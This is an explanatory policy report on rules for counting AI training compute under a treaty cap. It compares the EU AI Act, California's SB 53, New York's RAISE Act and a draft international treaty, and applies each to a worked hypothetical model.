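# What counts toward a cap on AI training compute

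## What a training-compute cap is and how training compute is calculated

A training-compute cap is a limit on how much computation anyone may use to make an artificial intelligence model. The computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation). A treaty with a cap of 10^25 FLOP would prohibit making any model that takes more than ten trillion trillion of these operations.

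Before releasing a model, a developer trains it, usually in several stages, and along the way runs other models that write some of its training data or grade its answers. Negotiators of a treaty that caps training compute have to decide how much of this work to include in the total. They need a counting rule for which operations to include and how to measure them, and an attribution rule for which model, developer or state those operations count against. Training compute is the total number of operations counted toward making a model under a given counting rule, so the same model can have much more training compute under one rule than under another.

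### Why a treaty would limit computation

Governments that want a cap are worried about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, before training starts and calculate it before release. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a cap mainly affects the richest developers.

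Another reason is that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which few companies can supply. The scheme in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on the need for these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

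A cap on training compute matters only if compute is related to capability. The best evidence for this link comes from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows that larger training runs reached lower loss across 231 language models. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Compute also predicts average scores over many tasks, but only weakly, and it is a poor guide to any single task.

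The link between training compute and capability has been weakening. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so a fixed cap allows stronger models over time. Newer training methods also produce more capability per operation. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, gave an example in a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, while o1-high, probably the same model with extra training in reasoning, scored 77%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the original compute. OpenAI has published no figure, so the guess could be wrong. Some of the gain also came from letting o1-high work longer on each answer.

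A cap could instead limit loss directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which is loss in another form, and adopt shared limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared the company's own loss curve but noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Comparing companies is also awkward because, as Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Compute has many measurement problems too, but a counting rule can cover every stage of training.

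### A cap and a trigger threshold

The European Union's AI Act also uses the figure of 10^25 FLOP, but as a trigger threshold, above which training stays lawful but legal duties begin. A developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce certain risks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has both a cap and a trigger threshold. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires official approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

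Most writing on how to count compute is about trigger thresholds, and its advice can't be applied to a cap without changes. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely, and they argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. Mistakes in this kind of filter are tolerable. If it misses a dangerous model, officials can still classify the model as risky under the AI Act, and a developer whose harmless model is caught has only run some unnecessary tests.

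Under a cap, a developer that undercounts its training compute not only avoids paperwork but also gets a model it could not otherwise lawfully have, perhaps one that no law-abiding competitor can match. Overcounting also does more harm under a cap, because it can prohibit a model that the parties meant to allow.

Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute. They reason that thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten, so even a badly wrong estimate changes little. That seems right for a threshold that triggers further scrutiny, but a developer under a cap of 10^25 FLOP could plan around the allowance. By leaving just under a fifth of its operations uncounted, it could perform nearly 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and still report a figure within the limit.

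### How developers make a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first large stage of training, the developer shows the model trillions of tokens and has it predict each one from those before it. The computer runs the text through the model to get a prediction (the forward pass), then works backwards from the error to calculate how to adjust each weight (the backward pass).

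Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Fine-tuning has usually taken little compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues put it at about 1% of pre-training compute.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates rollouts, which are answers or sequences of actions. The developer scores them with a reward model trained for the purpose or with a verifier, a model or program that checks whether a rollout is correct. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer need not train on every rollout, so this stage can generate far more tokens than it trains on. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of its compute budget for the model R1 on post-training. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning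 training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

Other models may also contribute. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Those outputs can be finished text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training data that a model has generated. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, Epoch AI estimates the cost of generating it at about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one. These are often successive versions from a single training run, but developers also merge models trained on quite different data. A model and the earlier models whose weights it was built from form a lineage.

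At release, the developer either sells access to the model or publishes its weights. If anyone can download and modify the weights, the model is open-weight, and other people may continue training it.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights. It includes answering customers' questions, but a good deal of it happens before release, when developers use models to generate rollouts, write synthetic data, and check answers. Much of the disagreement over counting rules is about whether this earlier inference is part of making the model.

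### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method starts from the model's design. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice that. At each layer the computer has to find how the error would change with the layer's weights, and also how it would change with the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. That adds 4N, for 6N in all. For training on D tokens:

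**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

Inference needs only the forward pass, whether the model is reading text or generating it:

**inference compute ≈ 2 × N × D**

N is the number of active parameters. Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and the idle parts perform no operations. The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, but omitting it usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25.

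The second method starts from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization**

A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, written FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations. Nvidia's A100, an example Heim and Koessler use, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. In practice, chips often have to wait for data to arrive from memory or for another calculation to finish. Utilization is the share of peak speed achieved in practice, and is typically between 20% and 60% for language models.

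The two methods agree fairly well. For the 23 models where both could be used, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product).

Experts disagree about which method should come first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a statement of principles from an association of large AI companies, calls the formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware method for regulators, because the formula requires details of design and training data that companies guard closely. However, hardware records cover everything that ran on the chips and cannot separate one technique from another. If a rule counts some techniques but not others, the developer has to either use the formula or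 run the excluded work on separate machines.

### The example model

To compare counting rules, suppose that a treaty caps training compute at 10^25 FLOP and that a developer makes a model in the following steps.

| Step | Model doing the work | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Example model, 200 billion active parameters | Trains on 6 trillion tokens |
| Generating rollouts | Example model | Writes 5 trillion tokens |
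| Training on rollouts | Example model | Trains on 1 trillion of those 5 trillion |
| Checking rollouts | Verifier, 100 billion parameters | Reads all 5 trillion |
| Writing synthetic data | In-house teacher, 500 billion parameters | Writes 4 trillion tokens |
| Training the teacher | In-house teacher | Trains on 3 trillion tokens |

The developer selects 1 trillion of the teacher's 4 trillion tokens and discards the rest. The 6 trillion tokens used in pre-training include the selected 1 trillion.

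Pre-training takes 6 × 200 billion × 6 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a plausible size for a real model. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 stayed within 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to company statements relayed by backslashN (2026) and a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform*.

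The hardware method can reproduce the figure. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilization, 10,000 of these chips would finish the pre-training in about 21 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates but not the utilization might not be able to tell whether the run exceeded the cap. The same three weeks amount to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilization and 1.08 × 10^25 at 60%, which is over the cap.

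By the formula's figure, pre-training uses 72% of the cap and leaves 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The counting rule determines whether the other five steps count toward the cap and, if so, whether they fit into the remainder.

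## How laws in force and a draft treaty define training compute

Negotiators of a cap could start from existing definitions of training compute. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training compute to set trigger thresholds, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses it to set a cap.

### The European Union

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" passes 10^25 FLOP. Such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this amount includes compute used to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", whether by pre-training it, fine-tuning it or generating synthetic data for it.

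In July 2025, the European Commission published a fuller definition in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will enforce these parts of the Act according to its published interpretation.

The annex defines training compute in two ways. The narrow definition covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", that is, to changing the model's weights. It applies to models without systemic risk, and so to the question of whether something is a general-purpose model, for which the Commission's guide figure is 10^23 FLOP. The developer has to calculate a broader, cumulative amount to determine whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP.

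Developers should generally count toward the cumulative amount all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission preferred a broad rule because training methods change too quickly for a complete list, but it does name some items that count. If a developer generates synthetic data and keeps it private, the compute used to generate it counts, including compute for data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the compute that trained those weights also counts.

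The Commission also lists work that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through the lessons people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
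- training the parent models used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- repeating calculations in order to save memory

The two meanings give different totals for the example model. Only pre-training (7.2 × 10^24 FLOP) and training on rollouts (1.2 × 10^24) change its weights, so the narrow total is 8.4 × 10^24. The cumulative total also includes 4 × 10^24 for writing the synthetic data. The annex does not mention rollouts, but the general rule seems to cover generating them (2 × 10^24) and checking them (1 × 10^24). That brings the cumulative total to 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP, even without the 9 × 10^24 used to train the teacher. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the narrow total would be 16% below the limit and the cumulative total 54% above it.

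Developers may estimate the total from the model's design or from the hardware. The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer must document its assumptions. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. But a developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used almost 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within the margin.

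The count also has no fixed end. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as work on the same model. A developer should estimate the total before that run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking compute for as long as the model exists and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Recital 111 refers only to work before deployment, so a developer could reasonably dispute whether training after release belongs in the total. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that another company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

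The threshold does not appear to have changed in 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, citing an internal note, that the Commission planned to review the threshold that year. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a legal measure it can adopt without a new law. The EU amended the AI Act in the summer, but the changes Mayer Brown (2026) describes concern other matters, mainly later deadlines for high-risk AI systems. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force. There is also no sign of a new edition of the guidelines.

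Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, ten times the EU figure. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

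The sentence does not mention synthetic data, merging, distillation or failed runs. Nor does the definition explain what makes a modification "material", how to estimate the total or how accurate the estimate must be. Because the total "shall include" the named items, they are a minimum and other work might count too. The example model therefore has at least three possible totals:

- 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, if only the operations that change its weights count
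- 1.14 × 10^25, if reinforcement learning also includes generating and checking rollouts
- 1.54 × 10^25, if the synthetic data counts as part of what the developer used to train the model

All three totals are far below 10^26, so a developer in California would have no reason to choose between them. A cap of 10^25 would permit the model if the lowest total were used, but prohibit it if either of the other two were.

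SB 53 also contains a kind of attribution rule. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a company that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it lightly is not a frontier developer, because someone else performed most of the operations. But the wording leaves some doubt. The New York law uses the same definition, and the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether that law applies to them.

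The resulting duties are mostly about disclosure. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. None of them needs permission to train a model. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend updates, as the National Law Review notes.

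New York began with a different definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The cost test included only the final training run, priced at average market rates for cloud computing. The act also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations its own training took. It did not add the frontier model's operations to the distilled model's total.

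In March 2026 New York's governor signed an amended version of the law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which drops the distillation clause and the cost test and applies from 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes its definition as taken nearly verbatim from California's. Under the new definition, a student model trained on a frontier model's outputs falls outside the law unless its own total compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

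Two earlier American texts also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models above it, but as Ansari records, the order is no longer in force. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analyzes a version of the bill that would have covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train. That version also had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and would have covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

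Cooley reports that at the end of March 2026 the United States had no federal law of this kind and the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. For Britain, Ansari found only a code of practice without statutory force.

### The draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A later draft, by Scher and colleagues (November 2025), defines a training run in Article II as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters. The draft defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training, or any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.

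Article IV of the draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training runs. Neither figure has changed since. The *Summary* published in May 2026 by MIRI, the institute behind the draft, repeats both, and the 2026 conference proceedings version of Scher and colleagues' paper keeps the 10^24 limit.

This definition is wider than the EU's in some ways and narrower in others. The draft counts large searches for training settings as training runs, whereas the Commission would exclude them if they only taught researchers what works. The draft appears narrower on synthetic data, because Article II mentions data generation in a separate definition of methods for creating frontier models but not in the definition of a training run. A developer could apparently have a large model generate trillions of tokens without adding anything to the total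 for the run that uses them.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that the lower limit on post-training is meant for models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many have open weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can stop anyone from modifying them heavily. The definition in Article II is broader than this purpose, since it covers every training run after pre-training, on new models as well as old ones. The wording of the limit mentions older models only as an example.

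The difference would matter for the example model. Its cap is ten times the draft's main limit, so the matching limit for post-training would be 10^24 FLOP. Training on rollouts takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would break the treaty if courts or inspectors followed the text, but comply if they followed the commentary.

The draft is also unclear on whether several runs on one model share a single limit, because it applies the limits to a "training run" without defining where one run ends and the next begins. If each run counts separately, the example model's pre-training is lawful under a 10^25 FLOP cap, and so is the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run that produced the teacher.

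Other provisions compensate for loose definitions. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code, give officials access to its data and estimate the run's total compute. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and they can refuse if they see the developer exploiting a gap in the definitions. Officials can also exempt whole categories of work, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

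| | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | 10^24 FLOP for a training run, 10^23 for a post-training run |
| Effect of exceeding it | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction | Public reports and incident reporting | Prohibition |
| Counted by name | Weight updates, private synthetic data, merged or reused weights | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large searches for training settings |
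| Left out by name | Public synthetic data, evaluations, exploratory research, training of distillation parents and reward models, repeated calculations | Nothing | Nothing, but officials may exempt categories of work |
| Unclear | Training after release | Synthetic data, rollouts, merging, failed runs | Synthetic data, whether runs add up, whether the post-training limit covers new models |
| Margin of error | 30% | None given | None given |
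| Example model | 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.54 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 for pre-training, then 1.2 to 4.2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning |

### From disclosure to prohibition

A developer that is unsure whether it has crossed a disclosure threshold can file the report anyway. In the EU, it can notify the Commission while arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, although it bears the burden of proof. Under a cap, an unsure developer has to give up the model or risk a violation, while a competitor in another country may interpret the rule more leniently and go ahead.

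When a definition can be read in more than one way, the EU has a court to decide which reading is right. MIRI explains that under the draft treaty, a technical body can update most definitions, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If the two countries disagreed about an unclear phrase, it would probably stay unclear.

Under the AI Act, officials can consider what a model can do as well as how much compute was used to train it. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. The model exceeds the guide figure of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, but it doesn't count as general-purpose because it can do only one task. A cap would need exemptions for models like this. The draft treaty allows exemptions, but officials would have to decide on each one, and governments could dispute those decisions.

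Some of the EU's exclusions would be easy to exploit under a cap. The developer of the example model could cut its cumulative total from 1.54 × 10^25 to 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP by publishing all 4 trillion tokens of its synthetic data. Few companies would give valuable data to their competitors just to avoid sending a notification, but a company might well do so if it could then use another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on a model that the cap would otherwise rule out.

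The AI Act lets a developer notify the Commission up to two weeks after crossing the threshold, which is soon enough to begin evaluating the model. But two weeks after a developer breaches a cap, the prohibited model already exists and its weights may have been copied. A prohibition therefore depends on estimates that developers make before training, when they know least about how many operations they will need. The draft treaty calls for such an estimate, but its only rule for a run that turns out larger than planned is that a state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it.

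The laws also leave out developers that a cap would have to cover. New York exempts universities in the state that do academic research on AI, and both states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Such limits are sensible in a law about products and large companies, but a government worried about the most capable models would want a cap to apply equally to a laboratory that trains one and never releases it. The draft treaty is better suited to this because its prohibition applies to the training run, regardless of who conducts it or what happens to the model afterwards.

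Drafters could replace the Commission's general rule with a closed list of operations that count. Developers would know what to count, but any method invented later would not count until someone amended the list, which is the problem the Commission wanted to avoid. Scher and colleagues instead use a list of permitted techniques. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only training techniques that the technical body has approved, so a new method is prohibited until officials have examined it and can decide how to count it. The drawback is that every new technique, including those that make models safer, would have to wait for approval before being used in a run of that size.

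## The view that only computation training the final model should count

The smallest total so far for the example model, 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, includes only the operations that changed its weights. Supporters of a narrow count want a rule close to that, which would count a model's own training and exclude most of the preparatory work, such as experiments and the training of other models.

### The case for a narrow count

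The scaling laws that justify limiting compute describe individual training runs. Researchers who fit these laws compare each model's final loss with the compute of the run that produced it, and ignore any earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates training compute in a similar way, adding up pre-training and post-training but leaving out supporting work such as generating synthetic data. If negotiators used such estimates to set a cap, they would have to count new models the same way, or the cap would be stricter than they intended.

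A narrow count also makes developers easier to compare. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical text, but one buys the text and the other generates it with its own model. Both have the same total under a narrow count. Erben and colleagues argue in their study for the Joint Research Centre that a counting rule should not create an artificial distinction between these two companies.

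Broader counts are easier to dispute because someone has to decide which model to attribute shared work to. One experiment may inform five later models, and there is no way to calculate how much of it belongs to each. Erben and colleagues see the same difficulty with models that help to train other models. They argue that even if a developer disclosed everything, it would be extremely hard to work out how much the helper's training had improved the data it produced. Their example is UltraFeedback, a project that used 17 models to create training data, many of them closed models whose owners had not disclosed their compute. For a narrow count, an inspector mainly needs to know the size of the final model and how much text it trained on.

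Supporters can also expect a narrow rule to last even as developers keep inventing new training methods. As long as training means changing a model's weights, developers can count the operations that change them.

These advantages used to come with little loss of accuracy. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI, so a narrow count included nearly all of it. Developers now use much more compute for other work.

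The argument from scaling laws has also weakened, because the laws predict pre-training loss, which reflects little of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article by Kaplan, gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 against 149).

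### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum recommends seven principles for measuring training compute. Two of them exclude work that developers actually perform:

- **Discarded versions.** Developers often try out several versions or branches of a model and abandon most of them. The Forum would leave these out because the final model does not explicitly include information from them.
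- **Recomputation.** To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. The Forum would leave out the repeated operations because they don't make the model more capable.

Another principle defines what a single model is. If a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains them further as a whole, the Forum would count all of their compute together. It would count a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter as two models, even if customers always use them together.

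The Forum would also accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The remaining principles are that all operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, and that developers may choose either method of estimation.

The Forum represents large developers, which a threshold or cap would bind, and both exclusions reduce the totals they would have to report. Its reasons may still be right, and the one for recomputation seems sound. But the brief is meant to help decide which models need particular safety measures, and its principle about variants would work differently under a cap. Reporting only the best variant saves paperwork when the duty is to report, but under a cap every variant would have to be lawful. The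 brief also does not mention synthetic data, distillation or reward models, which account for much of the current disagreement.

### The Joint Research Centre framework

Erben and colleagues build on the Forum's brief, but their framework has a general three-rule test for unlisted techniques.

Under the first rule, all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters counts by default. For a doubtful technique, the developer asks two questions:

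1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question is meant to separate work that is useful only for this model from work that could help train others. Erben and colleagues therefore exclude generating reusable synthetic data and training the models that generate it, just as they would exclude preparing an ordinary dataset. They also exclude discarded branches and failed experiments.

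The second rule is to estimate every total by both the hardware method and the formula, and to use the geometric mean of the two results. The third rule is the 20% allowance. A developer only has to certify that its minor techniques stay below that share, but the regulator can require it to count any that seem risky.

Applied to the example model, the two questions seem to give these answers:

| Step | FLOP | Does it count? |
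|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes, it updates the weights |
| Training on rollouts | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes, it updates the weights |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 10^24 | Yes, the rollouts depend on the model's current state |
| Checking rollouts | 1 × 10^24 | Yes, the scores apply to those rollouts |
| Writing synthetic data | 4 × 10^24 | No, other models could use the text |
| Training the teacher | 9 × 10^24 | No, it is a separate model |
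| **Total counted** | **1.14 × 10^25** | |

This total is 14% over the cap, but the developer could dispute it. Erben and colleagues apply their test to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the answers come from an earlier version of the model, and another model grades them. Erben and colleagues class the answers and grades as reusable data, so they don't count the computation that produced them. They do count the computation used to calculate how likely the earlier version was to give each answer, because those probabilities are of no use for training a different model.

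Rollouts are also answers that a model writes and something else grades, and a developer could store them and train another model on them. If they are reusable data, the example model's total falls to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, under the cap. But the framework counts the games that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, played against itself during training, and these look just as similar to rollouts.

An annex to the study allows developers to exclude computation whose outputs never enter the calculations that update the model. The example developer trains on only a fifth of its rollouts, so it could leave out the computation used to generate and check the rest and report yet another total, 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had little information about reinforcement learning for reasoning and would need more detail to give definitive guidance. Their test works well for ordinary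 pre-training, but the narrow count is still open to dispute.

### Discarded branches and failed experiments

Erben and colleagues also exclude failed experiments, but their reason differs from the Forum's. They argue that these experiments advance the field as a whole. Every developer relies on earlier research without counting the compute it used toward a new model's total, and Erben and colleagues would treat a company's own experiments the same way.

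This view excludes a large amount of work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on R&D compute. The final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. These estimates have wide margins of error. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and basic research, so discarded branches are only part of it. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the operations is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

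Experiments also affect how capable later models are. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

**(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

With these exponents, a company that used ten times as much compute for research, with the same labor, would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The equation is a simplification, but Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on its exact form and supports rules restricting research compute. Kaplan's forecast also supports such rules. As 机器之心 reports it, a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and synthetic data.

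This is good evidence that a cap on final runs would not limit an important source of progress. It is weaker evidence for adding experiments to a particular model's total, because the lessons of an experiment can improve every model the company trains afterwards, and its competitors' models too if the results get out. If all the experiments counted toward the next model's total, a company could train a small, unimportant model first and count them toward that one. A separate limit on computation used for research would avoid this problem.

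Even so, a treaty would need a stricter definition of "discarded" than the Forum or the framework provides. Suppose the developer of the example model pre-trains ten versions and keeps the best one, performing 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP but reporting 7.2 × 10^24. Choosing among nearly identical versions probably gains little, but the developer could also have the rejected versions write training data for the one it keeps. As long as other models could use the text, the framework would count neither the training of the rejected versions nor the writing. Erben and colleagues count a branch if the developer merges its weights into the final model. A treaty could extend this principle by accepting a branch as discarded only if neither its weights nor its outputs went into the final model.

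### Using a narrow count for a cap

Erben and colleagues designed their framework to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. Leaving operations out of the count doesn't change that ranking if every developer leaves out a similar share, but under a cap it lets developers train a larger model.

Erben and colleagues based the 20% allowance on measurement error. Given the average gap between the two estimation methods, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower estimate, which they rounded up to 20%. But measurement error can raise or lower the total, whereas leaving out computation always lowers it.

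Generating rollouts, for instance, makes up 17.5% of the example model's 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer treated that step as minor, it could report 9.4 × 10^24 and keep the model, unless the regulator asked for the step to be counted. The Forum's 5% allowance has the same flaw on a smaller scale. A treaty could still spare developers from keeping detailed records by having them add a generous rough estimate for minor techniques instead of leaving them out.

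The choice of average could also decide whether a model is legal. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If a developer's two estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would be just over the cap, at 1.006 × 10^25, and the harmonic mean just under it, at 9.92 × 10^24. A cautious treaty would use the higher estimate unless the developer could explain the difference.

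Negotiators could compensate for uncounted computation by setting a lower cap if the uncounted share stayed constant, but developers would have a strong reason to increase that share. The example developer cannot do much more pre-training without exceeding the cap, but the framework lets it use as much computation as it likes to generate better synthetic data.

Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute creates an incentive to design models that "comply technically" while defeating the definition's purpose. As one safeguard, they suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This would catch some evasion, but it would also catch developers that had found a more efficient method, and regulators could not tell the two apart from a high score alone.

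A developer can use several existing models as the starting point for a single mixture-of-experts model. For practicality, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest one, so ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP. They admit that developers could hide compute this way, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if evidence of abuse appears. Under a cap, a developer would already have a model built with ten times the permitted compute by the time regulators had that evidence.

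## The view that all computation behind a model should count

The main argument for a broad count is that developers will shift work into whatever steps the rule leaves out, because operations there take chip time and electricity but don't use up any of the allowance under the cap. The narrow rules, for instance, exclude training the teacher, so the developer of the example model could use a teacher that took a hundred times as much compute to train and still report the same total.

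A rule that counts only weight updates can exclude most of the computation behind a model. For AlphaGo Zero, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move of self-play took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took 10^11 FLOP, so such a rule would have counted about 0.2% of the total.

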